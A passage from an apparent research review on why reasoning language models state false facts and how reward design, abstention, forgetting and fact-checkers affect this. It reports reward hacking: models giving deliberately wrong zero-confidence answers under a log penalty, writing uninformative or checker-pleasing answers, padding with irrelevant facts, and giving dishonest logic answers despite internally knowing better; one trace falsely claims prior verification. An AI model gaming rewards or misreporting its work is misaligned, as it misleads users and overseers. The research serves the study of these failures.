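The content of the traces also helped, especially over many attempts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts stated in each trace, removed any that gave away the answer, and showed the rest to the model with reasoning off. The model did much better with these facts than with filler of the same length. In the Nepal example, Gemini named the wrong king when it answered directly, but named the right one after a list of earlier kings.

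Recalling related facts can help a model answer a question, but recalling false ones could lead it to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check the facts in every trace. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the traces with only correct facts ended in a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

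These gaps overstate the effect of a false fact, because a hard question tends to produce both false facts and wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared traces for the same question, plotting the success rate with false facts against the rate without them. The lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no effect. But chance variation also flattens such a line, and some of the rates rest on as few as ten traces. As Yu and colleagues point out, the researchers observed the false facts and did not insert them, so something else about those traces, such as low confidence, could explain the lower accuracy. To test the effect directly, researchers could change one true fact in a trace to a false one and let the model finish.

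### Right answers that become wrong

A model's average accuracy can rise with reasoning even if it gets many questions wrong that it answered correctly without reasoning. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* compares how five Qwen3 models answer the same TriviaQA questions with reasoning off and on.

| Model size | Accuracy, off → on | Wrong became right | Right became wrong |
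|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.7B | 24.7 → 31.6% | 12.3% | 5.4% |
| 4B | 39.8 → 46.1% | 12.2% | 5.8% |
| 8B | 52.2 → 56.4% | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| 14B | 59.1 → 62.8% | 10.5% | 6.8% |
| 32B | 61.2 → 65.1% | 10.2% | 6.3% |

Reasoning improved every model overall, but each model also got wrong some of the questions it had answered correctly without reasoning, from about 10% of them for the largest model to 22% for the smallest. On Natural Questions, the gains and losses were closer in size. Reasoning changed 9.4% of the 8B model's answers from wrong to right and 8.1% from right to wrong.

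One model correctly answered that Australia administers Christmas Island when it replied directly, but when it reasoned first, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. The reasoning traces behind such changes often contained phrases like "Hmm, not sure", so the model may have known the fact only weakly.

Reasoning did not cause all of these changes. The models generate text partly at random, so some answers would also change if the same question were asked twice in the same mode. The comparison did not measure how often this happens, and it used slightly different sampling settings for the two modes. It also counted abstentions as wrong, so some of the answers that "became wrong" may have been abstentions.

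Other data from the same work suggest that at least some of the changes are consistent across repeated samples. To find training questions for the 4B model, the researchers sampled six answers per question in each mode and kept the questions that one mode nearly always got right and the other nearly always got wrong. They kept about 7% of 76,523 questions, counting both directions. That is well below the 18% of test questions on which the 4B model's answer changed, but the selection rule was much stricter.

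### Medical questions

Reasoning looks most helpful in medicine. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, tested 11 models on seven medical tasks and found that step-by-step prompting reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons. This figure doesn't measure how large the reductions were.

Medical questions may differ from questions about obscure people because the prompt often contains much of the information needed to answer. A case report lists symptoms, test results and dates, and a model that works through them can rule out a first diagnosis that doesn't fit them. The general knowledge involved, such as which diseases cause a fever, also appears in many texts, whereas an obscure politician's birthplace may appear in only one and can't be worked out by reasoning.

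Kim and colleagues also use a different measure. They count any misleading medical content as a hallucination, including faulty reasoning, and they attribute 64–72% of the hallucinations to failures of causal or temporal reasoning rather than missing knowledge. Step-by-step prompting should reduce such reasoning errors even if it doesn't improve recall.

Reasoning gave a less favourable result on a task that depends on recalling codes. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) tested Qwen3 models on matching German tumour diagnoses to standard codes, which a model can't deduce from the descriptions. Switching reasoning on did not improve accuracy and often lowered it. But the researchers ran the reasoning mode on only a tenth of the test data, because it was over 100 times slower, and many replies in both modes weren't valid codes.

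*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) compared medical models and found that reasoning models hallucinated on 68.7% of prompts and other models on 64.7%. The two groups contained different models, so the difference may not be due to reasoning or reinforcement learning.

### What this means for training

Longer traces can't be the only reason some models make more errors after reinforcement learning. Reasoning raised every Qwen3 model's TriviaQA score, but DeepMath-Zero scored much lower than its parent on the same test.

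On the other hand, some errors that look like effects of training may come from longer reasoning when the model is used. OpenAI increased the amount of reasoning before an answer about tenfold from o1 to o3. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, longer reasoning alone added 12 percentage points to the error rate of o3-mini, a related model, mostly because it gave wrong answers to questions it had declined when reasoning less. Similarly, o3 made more errors than o1 on PersonQA and abstained much less often. If part of that rise in errors came from longer reasoning, OpenAI could have reduced it with a lower effort setting, without retraining.

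The effect of more reasoning also varies between tests, even of the same model. When it reasoned more, GPT-OSS-20B invented fewer details in PHANTOMBENCH but made many more errors on SimpleQA. Reasoning lowered both GPT models' average failure rates in HalluHard but slightly raised Qwen3-32B's rate of tool hallucinations in Yin and colleagues' experiment.

Training may be the cause of errors that appear only when a model reasons at length. Reinforcement learning on mathematics rewards a model for ending a long trace with a definite answer, and this could be why GPT-OSS-20B, after a long trace, answers questions that it declines after a short one. Testing only the finished model can't show whether it had this tendency before the mathematics training. Researchers would have to save checkpoints during that training and test each one at several reasoning lengths. If long traces led to more guessing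 only in the later checkpoints, training would have created the problem, even though a user could avoid it by choosing a lower effort setting.

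## Evidence on whether training erases knowledge

Neural networks can lose earlier abilities when they train on a new task, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. To find out whether training a model on mathematics makes it lose facts, researchers have to test it before and after the training. But a model that starts getting a question wrong may still store the answer.

### Facts a model stores but doesn't state

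Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, studied OLMo 2, a family of open models whose training text is public. They asked the models multiple-choice questions about facts in that text, then used a linear probe to look for signs of the same facts inside the models. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts something, such as whether an answer is right, from a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal activity.

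For rare facts, the probe scored 84%, but the models answered correctly only 54% of the time, though the two figures aren't on the same scale. The gap was smaller in larger models. With no examples in the prompt, the probe scored only 51% to 64% on questions about events after the training text ended, so its higher score on rare facts seems to reflect something the models had learned.

Ye and colleagues classify facts that a model saw in training but gets wrong. They call such a fact latent knowledge if the probe still finds a strong internal signal for it, and erased if the signal is weak. A weak signal isn't enough to conclude that the fact was erased, because the model may never have learned a fact that appeared once in its training text, or may store it in a form that the probe can't read.

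Most studies of forgetting measure only a model's answers, so they can't distinguish a fact that training erased from one that the model still stores but no longer produces.

### Counting losses question by question

Average accuracy can hide forgetting, because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared almost 30 trained models with their starting checkpoints on individual multiple-choice questions. It measured the share of questions that a model got right before training and wrong afterwards.

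Some of these changes come from guessing. If a model gets a share *a* of the questions right before training and *b* afterwards, and each question has *k* options, the expected share of lucky guesses that later become errors is

(1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *b*)

Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, and 10% of the questions go from right to wrong. The correction for guessing attributes 2 of those 10 points to chance, which leaves 8% as forgetting. (The paper gives about 6% for this example, but its formula gives 8%.) The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks at random, so facts that the model recalls only on some attempts can look forgotten when nothing has changed.

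When developers trained pretrained models to reason, forgetting was low in most subjects, moderate for general knowledge and large for questions about culture. Ordinary training to follow instructions caused about as much forgetting. Harmon and colleagues saw similar patterns after reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, so they didn't separate the two. But most of the reasoning models in this group were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the results are better evidence about imitating another model than about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

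Some of the largest losses had little to do with knowledge. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which was trained with GRPO, seemed to forget a great deal in many subjects, mainly because it followed the prompt badly and sometimes wrote random text in several languages. Models trained by imitation to write code also did badly. When the options were numbers, they tended to answer with the number instead of the letter beside it. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can count knowledge as forgotten when the model still has it but the test failed to draw it out.

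Intellect-2, a 32-billion-parameter model made by training an existing reasoning model with reinforcement learning, showed almost no forgetting. But it also barely improved at mathematics, so the result may only show that the training changed the model little.

### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

A fairer test is to train the same model on the same questions with each method. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, did this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. Their reinforcement learning used GRPO, with a reward for success and no penalty for drifting from the original model. For SFT on mathematics, they trained the model to imitate correct solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the methods at equal performance on the new task.

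Six tests measured forgetting, including MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), TruthfulQA and tests of common sense, instruction following and programming. Performance on these tests stayed almost the same as reinforcement learning improved the new skill. It fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), most sharply after training on mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict forgetting from how far a model had drifted from its starting point. They measured drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible output *y*:

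KL = Σ π₀(*y*) log(π₀(*y*)/π(*y*))

Here π₀ is the starting model and π the trained one. The divergence is zero if both models give every output the same probability, and it grows when the trained model gives little probability to outputs that were likely under the starting model. If the starting model gives each of two answers a 50% chance and the trained one gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51. The researchers averaged it over prompts from the new task, so they didn't need to list everything the model might forget.

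KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (*R*² = 0.96) in a small network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even, and for 71% in the language models. Measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for only 34% to 58% in the small network. This fits Yao and colleagues' observation that GLM-4-Z1-32B improved on factual questions although its weights had changed far more than DeepMath-Zero's.

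The digit task also shows why reinforcement learning might cause less drift. For a picture of a 4, any even digit counts as correct. SFT might teach the network to answer "0" for every even number, even if it hardly ever gave that answer before. Reinforcement learning only strengthens correct answers that the network already gives. If it starts with a 60% chance of "4", 20% of "8" and 20% of "3", removing the wrong answer and rescaling the rest gives 75% and 25%. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this is the smallest change that leaves only correct answers. (The proof uses the divergence with the two models swapped, which predicted forgetting nearly as well, with an *R*² of 0.93.)

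SFT doesn't have to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. The digit network forgot less when trained on labels chosen to minimise drift than when trained with reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning did as well as reinforcement learning itself. Forgetting seems to depend on how far the training answers are from those the model would have given anyway. *RL's Razor* and work by Chen and colleagues, summarised in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026), both attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to training on the model's own outputs.

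*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* includes a similar experiment on a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base. The experiment trained the model on about 47,000 mathematics problems, once with GRPO and once with SFT on a stronger model's reasoning. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics, average of four sets | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
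| HeadQA, medical questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| CoQA, conversations about a passage | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval, recognising false answers | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, while SFT lowered every score outside mathematics. But SFT lowered the score on HeadQA, the test that depends most on stored facts, by less than 3 points. The large losses were on tests that give the model a passage, an instruction or an answer to judge. The 2.3% score on HaluEval is far below chance, so the format of the answers is a more likely cause than forgotten facts, as with the low scores in Li and Ng's comparison. Even the apparent forgetting after SFT may therefore be largely a change in how the model responds.

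The model trained with reinforcement learning again drifted less from the original model. On mathematics problems its KL divergence from the original was 0.084, compared with 0.372 for another SFT model, which had learned from solutions without long reasoning. On IFEval the figures were 0.019 and 0.283. In one case the researchers asked for a resignation email and checked which tokens the original model would have ranked differently. They found 14 in the reinforcement learning model's reply and 158 in the reply from the model that had imitated long reasoning. Many of the 158 were words like "Wait" and "Hmm", which the model had carried over from mathematics to a task that didn't need them.

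### Later studies

Studies from 2026 mostly find that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), although few of them test factual knowledge. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that applying reinforcement learning to distilled DeepSeek models hardly affected their ability to follow instructions. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) cites a comparison in which reinforcement learning also preserved more prior knowledge than SFT in models that handle both text and images.

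Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, examined Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training on science questions. They identified 297 attention heads, components that move information between tokens, which the original model used to answer chemistry questions. After two passes through the training data, the model trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still used 59.0% of these heads, and the model trained with reinforcement learning used 72.5%. But the second model had been through SFT first, so the experiment doesn't show what reinforcement learning does alone.

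The model trained with reinforcement learning also forgot less, despite a larger KL divergence. Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest from this that divergence may not reliably predict forgetting. However, they measured divergence on the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues' rule concerns divergence on the new task, so the two results don't directly conflict.

Reinforcement learning can still make a model lose abilities. According to *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), long training on hard mathematics problems can make a model fail easy problems that it could previously solve, even when it has many attempts. This shows that learning from its own outputs doesn't always protect a model from forgetting. However, the forgetting was within mathematics, which the training affects most directly, so it doesn't show that a model also loses facts such as birth dates.

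### Measurements inside the models

Shenfeld and colleagues also compared internal activity on random Wikipedia paragraphs, a test closer to factual knowledge than most of their others. They used a variant of the similarity measure in Yin and colleagues' study of tool requests, where 1 means no change. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94, and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56. A high score shows that the model still relates the paragraphs to one another in much the same way, but it could still have lost individual dates or names.

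Bottman and Oblomkov used a linear probe to test whether models that had stopped giving honest answers could still distinguish true from false. In their logic task, some rewards had led models to answer "follows" to almost every puzzle, whether or not the conclusion followed. The researchers fitted the probe to the model's activity before reinforcement learning, then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed in this way.

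After training, the probe still separated puzzles whose conclusion follows from those whose conclusion doesn't. Given one of each, it scored the first higher 92% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. (This is the AUROC, which is 50% for a useless probe.) But the scores had shifted. Suppose the probe gave −2 to puzzles whose conclusion didn't follow and +2 to the others before training, with a cutoff at 0. If training moves these scores to +1 and +4, the probe still ranks the puzzles correctly, but both scores are now above the cutoff. With its original cutoff, the probe classed 55% to 98% of the puzzles without a valid conclusion as valid, much as the models did.

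The models therefore kept the information they needed to answer correctly, and training changed their answers. In the runs that stayed honest or recovered, the probe with its original cutoff was right 91% to 99.6% of the time.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a small OLMo 2 model (about a billion weights) through 13 checkpoints of RLVR. Its accuracy on grade-school word problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of only three problems in a sample of 128.

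To see whether the model had become better at recognising mistakes, Bangera and Gupta inserted errors into its correct solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number. They trained a new probe at each checkpoint to tell altered solutions from correct ones. For this kind of error, the probe's AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, and it varied even less for the other two kinds. The same method could detect changes from training, however. It distinguished early checkpoints from late ones with an AUROC of 0.93 using their activity at the final answer, but could hardly distinguish them using their activity during the reasoning.

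The first checkpoint came after 200 steps of training, so the study would miss anything that changed before then. The gain in accuracy was also small, and larger changes in behaviour might come with larger changes inside the model.

Neither experiment tests memory for facts about the world. A logic puzzle includes all the facts needed to solve it, and a model that forgets a sum can recompute it, which isn't possible for a fact like someone's birthplace. These studies show that training can change a model's answers while leaving the underlying information in place, but they can't show how often this happens with stored facts. OLMo 2 would be a good model for testing this because its training text and checkpoints are public. Ye and colleagues compared RLVR with SFT in this model family, but on mathematics and code. Researchers could repeat that comparison with rare facts, using a probe and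 direct questions before and after RLVR.

### How well forgetting explains the errors

Forgetting is a poor explanation for most of the increases in factual errors. It doesn't fit o3, whose accuracy rose along with its errors. Harmon and colleagues found minimal forgetting in the s1.1 models, which learned to reason by imitating a small set of examples. Yet s1.1 abstained far less often than its parent model on AbstentionBench, so abstention can fall sharply with little loss of knowledge.

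MiMo-7B-RL-Zero and DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points or more on TriviaQA, which greater willingness to answer can't explain. These losses are hard to reconcile with the small amount of forgetting in *RL's Razor*, but the tests differ. Most of the evidence that reinforcement learning preserves knowledge comes from multiple-choice questions, on which a model only has to recognise the right answer. TriviaQA requires the model to produce the answer, and it could lose that ability before it loses the ability to recognise the answer.

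DeepMath-Zero's repetitive reasoning explains some of its losses, and unfamiliar prompts may explain others. To test whether the remaining losses reflect erased knowledge, researchers could sample many answers to each question the model used to get right. If the correct answers reappear, the model still has the facts but has become worse at producing them, which more training on factual questions might repair. If they don't reappear and probes don't detect them either, erasure is the more likely explanation. Until then, erasure remains possible for these two models, but a change in how models answer fits the wider evidence better.

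## Experiments that change the reward

If a reward trains a model to state falsehoods, a different reward should prevent this. Researchers have tried rewarding models for abstaining, for stating their confidence honestly, or for writing answers that agree with documents. If such a reward removes factual errors without reducing mathematical skill, the errors aren't a necessary result of learning to reason.

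### Paying more for abstention than for a wrong answer

Rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing, because a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they trained the same models with a two-level reward that also gave −1 for abstentions. Both versions used GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions.

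The table gives averages over CRAG and three other question sets, which the models answered without documents to consult. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 27% |
| Two-level reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 29% |
| Three-level reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 59% |
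| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Two-level reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 37% |
| Three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

The two-level reward raised the error rate by 9 to 10 points, although accuracy also rose, and abstentions almost disappeared. The guessing explanation predicts these changes, and they show that an outcome reward can increase factual errors. But the training questions were factual, and before training the models abstained on about 15% of the test questions. There were therefore probably many abstentions for the reward to discourage, whereas there are usually very few in mathematics training.

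Abstaining less often doesn't always raise a model's error rate. When Llama could read retrieved documents, the two-level reward lowered its error rate from 54.1% to 47.7%, because it got so many more questions right.

The three-level reward worked mainly by making the models answer less. Qwen gave 48 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 4 fewer right ones. The models tended to abstain on questions they would have gotten wrong, since precision rose to about 60% for both. On a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, Llama trained with the three-level reward abstained on 84.5%, while Llama trained with the two-level reward got nearly all of them wrong.

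Wei, Yang and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If the reward for abstaining is *a*, answering has a higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2. The next table shows Llama's results on CRAG with documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even chance of being right | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
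| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Errors fell each time the reward rose, with the training otherwise unchanged. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced errors by 7.5 per 100 questions and correct answers by only about one. The next increase reduced errors by 3.6 and correct answers by 6, so a higher reward isn't always better.

The penalty for wrong answers didn't harm the model's mathematical skill. On GSM8K, which was not part of the training, accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6% and abstentions from 0.7% to 2.7%. By contrast, a model trained with supervised fine-tuning to say "I don't know" on factual questions it had failed in all 256 attempts declined 91.3% of the GSM8K problems. These results show that factual training can preserve mathematical skill, but not how well a model would learn mathematics under the three-level reward.

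### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach is to let the model answer every question but make it state how confident it is. Damani and colleagues used the reward

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. The squared term is called the Brier score. A wrong answer with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and one with 10% confidence earns −0.01.

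If the chance of being right is *p*, the model does best by stating a confidence of *q* = *p*, which earns *p*² on average. This rises with *p*, so the model also gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this works only if the penalty has a limit. A logarithmic penalty has none, so a model can do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns zero. With natural logarithms, this beats an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below about 65%. In a toy prediction task, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty gave deliberately wrong answers almost every time, and its accuracy fell to 0%. With the Brier score, accuracy was 34.4%, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02.

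The confidence reward barely reduced accuracy in mathematics. But accuracy on the five other question sets was slightly lower than under the ordinary reward, so the model gave fewer wrong answers only if it abstained more.

This reward still favours guessing over abstaining. "I don't know" with zero confidence earns nothing, while a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.04 on average if the model states 20% confidence. The low stated confidence warns readers that the guess may be wrong, and software could hide answers below a chosen confidence. Hiding them would reduce false statements only if the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones on factual questions, which it barely did under the ordinary reward.

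### Checking each reasoning step

An outcome reward also gives no penalty for false statements in a trace that ends in the right answer. Li and Ng designed FSPO (factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization) to penalise them. A checking model compares each sentence of the trace with passages from Wikipedia. The sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The reward for the whole reply is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is right.

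FSPO then adjusts the advantage that GRPO gives to each sentence. A contradicted sentence in a successful reply gets a negative advantage instead of a positive one. In the earlier example of the dam in Mexico, training would make the claim about Colombia less likely even though the final answer was right. A supported sentence in an unsuccessful reply gets a positive advantage. But a false statement that the passages don't mention scores 0, so training still reinforces it when the reply is successful.

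Li and Ng trained three models on about 8,000 mathematics problems using the ordinary answer reward and 2,000 factual questions using FSPO. The table gives scores in per cent before and after training, and higher is better on every test.

| Starting model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 65.2 → 89.5 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
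| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 73.2 → 89.4 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 77.5 → 86.2 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

About four fifths of the training questions were mathematics, and scores rose a great deal on both mathematics and the factual tests, so reinforcement learning can improve both at once. Some of the gain may come from better formatting, since two of the models started well below chance on HaluEval-QA. The researchers didn't count abstentions, so the scores can't show whether the models answered fewer questions.

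Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same questions with only the answer reward to isolate the effect of checking the reasoning. The model trained with FSPO scored higher on HaluEval-QA throughout training, and its replies were more factual at about the same length. They plot these results without exact figures and don't say whether the answer reward alone made the model worse than it was before training. Adding factual questions stopped improving HaluEval-QA scores at 2,000 questions, and mathematics scores fell when there were 8,000.

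### Scoring long answers

FSPO and KnowRL, another method from 2025, were developed for short questions with a known answer. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of training to long answers. They first compared two reasoning models with ordinary ones on six sets of prompts, including requests for biographies. An automatic system called VeriScore extracted the claims from each answer, searched Google for evidence and counted the claims that the evidence supported.

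| Model | Supported claims per answer | Share of claims supported |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.7 | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.0 | 44.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21.9 | 51.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 27.3 | 38.3% |

Both reasoning models had a lower share of supported claims on all six sets, so longer answers alone can't explain their errors. QwQ wrote more supported claims than Qwen2.5-32B, but its unsupported claims must have increased by a much larger proportion. R1 wrote fewer supported claims than V3.

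Yao and colleagues found that R1 was better than V3 at short factual questions. R1 may therefore recall individual facts well but add more doubtful details when it writes at length. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code didn't address factuality, but comparing finished models can't isolate that cause.

The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before writing long answers, using the reward

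*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*B*

Here *T* is the number of claims and *F* is the number of those that are supported. *B* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance, with λ and μ setting the weights of detail and relevance. A reply in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

The model first went through supervised fine-tuning on its own most accurate answers, and then through GRPO. The next table compares several versions of the reward. "Preferred" is the share of comparisons in which a stronger judge, GPT-4o, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

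| Reward terms | Share supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |

The model trained with the second version of the reward scored best on factual accuracy but gave the least useful answers. It had learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model that was asked about Leon Wildes said he was an immigration attorney, then wrote at length about immigration law.

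In the main version, which rewarded precision and relevance, unsupported claims fell by half and supported claims rose by nearly a quarter. So the model didn't improve just by saying less, although it may have learned to use facts it already knew rather than learned new ones. Supervised fine-tuning raised precision from 45.0% to 55.9%, almost half of the total rise. During GRPO, both the reasoning traces and the answers grew longer at first, so reinforcement learning can lengthen reasoning without making the final answers less factual.

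In an answer about Bellevue Hospital in New York, for example, the original model claimed that the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine had worked there as a psychiatrist. The trained model left out such details, but in its trace it called the hospital's address correct "as I've verified it before", although it had no search engine. The reward covers only claims in the final answer, so it doesn't discourage false claims like this one in the trace.

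### An all-or-nothing check

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward for both long and short answers. A checking model compares the whole answer with passages from the web and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. A model that always answered "I don't know" would get a perfect score, because that answer contradicts nothing. A penalty for drifting from the original model counteracts this by discouraging the trained model from abandoning answers it used to give.

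The researchers applied this method to Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, which were already reasoning models. The first two rows below are error rates, each averaged over two tests, and the other rows are accuracies.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Incorrect claims in long answers | 61.9 → 37.5% | 66.2 → 37.7% |
| Wrong short answers | 60.6 → 27.6% | 68.7 → 41.9% |
| GSM8K mathematics | 92.8 → 93.4% | 91.1 → 90.7% |
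| Minerva mathematics | 80.7 → 82.3% | 82.8 → 83.8% |
| PopQA, with no option to abstain | 20.2 → 20.6% | 16.4 → 16.4% |
| GPQA, with no option to abstain | 48.2 → 48.8% | 44.2 → 42.6% |

In the last two rows, the models' accuracy hardly changed when they had to answer every question, so they had neither gained nor lost much knowledge. When Qwen3-8B could abstain, its error rate on PopQA fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, because it declined 55.2% of the questions. Its precision, the share of attempted answers that were correct, rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, so it had become better at choosing which questions to answer.

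In biographies, Qwen3-8B made an average of 30.0 claims before training and 13.6 afterwards. The number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after), so the trained model made about 16 fewer incorrect claims per biography.

Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried a reward based on VeriScore's precision. It reduced errors less than the all-or-nothing reward did and left mathematics performance almost unchanged. It also lowered Qwen3-8B's score for helpful conversation from 54.7 to 42.2, while the all-or-nothing reward lowered it to 53.9.

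In another run, the reward was a language model's rating of overall answer quality. The share of incorrect claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%, and its GSM8K score fell from 92.8% to 88.1%. Rewarding answers for seeming good can also increase errors, then, which matters for models such as o3, whose training may include both kinds of reward.

Mathematics scores stayed stable partly because the researchers stopped training if the score on any of their skill tests, which included GSM8K and Minerva, fell by more than 10%. But the actual changes were much smaller than that.

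### Comparing reasoning with direct answers

Reasoning sometimes turns a model's right answer into a wrong one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* introduces MARGO, which tries to prevent this by putting six replies with reasoning and two without in each GRPO group. Each reply earns 1 if its answer is right and −1 otherwise, plus a small bonus for correct format.

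Suppose three of the six reasoned replies and both direct replies are correct. The average reward is then 0 among the reasoned replies but 0.25 in the whole group. Including the direct replies therefore lowers the advantage of a correct reasoned reply from 1 to 0.75 and that of an incorrect one from −1 to −1.25, before GRPO adjusts for the spread of rewards. If both direct replies had been incorrect, including them would have raised both advantages.

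Average accuracy on six factual question sets rose from 22.8% to 25.5% for Qwen3-4B and from 27.6% to 29.6% for Qwen3-8B. Ordinary GRPO, which used the same questions but only reasoned replies, reached 23.3% and 27.9%, so most of the gain came from including direct replies. Average accuracy on three competition mathematics sets rose slightly, from 78.0% to 78.5% and from 79.2% to 80.7%.

The gains depended on choosing training questions on which the two modes gave clearly different results. When trained on the same number of randomly chosen questions, Qwen3-4B hardly improved. Abstentions count as wrong in both the reward and the tests, so part of the gain could come from guessing more often, and the error rate could have risen.

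### Errors and costs of checkers

Automatic fact-checking relies on search results and another language model, which can make mistakes. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did not have people check their results, because this would have cost an estimated $4 per answer. But different automatic graders can give similar results when an effect is large. With three such graders, Llama's error rate on CRAG was 43–45% before training with the three-level reward and 18–20% after.

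A check for contradictions can also miss errors about obscure subjects. Chen, Asai and colleagues collected at most ten web pages for each training question and dropped questions with fewer than three. If none of the pages mentions an obscure politician's birthplace, a response that invents one can still earn the full reward. Models are especially likely to invent facts about such subjects, so the check may be least reliable where these errors are most common.

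Models can exploit even an accurate checker. When the penalty for drift was weak, a model trained with the all-or-nothing reward learned to write very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this. When the same researchers replaced the all-or-nothing reward with a rating from 0 to 10, the model learned to write in styles the checker favoured.

Checking also takes a lot of computing power and time. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used 32 high-end graphics processors only to extract and verify claims, and had to cut the time per answer from about two minutes to less than five seconds. In the other team's tests, the all-or-nothing check was two to four times as fast as a VeriScore reward because it evaluates the whole answer at once.

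### From remedy to cause

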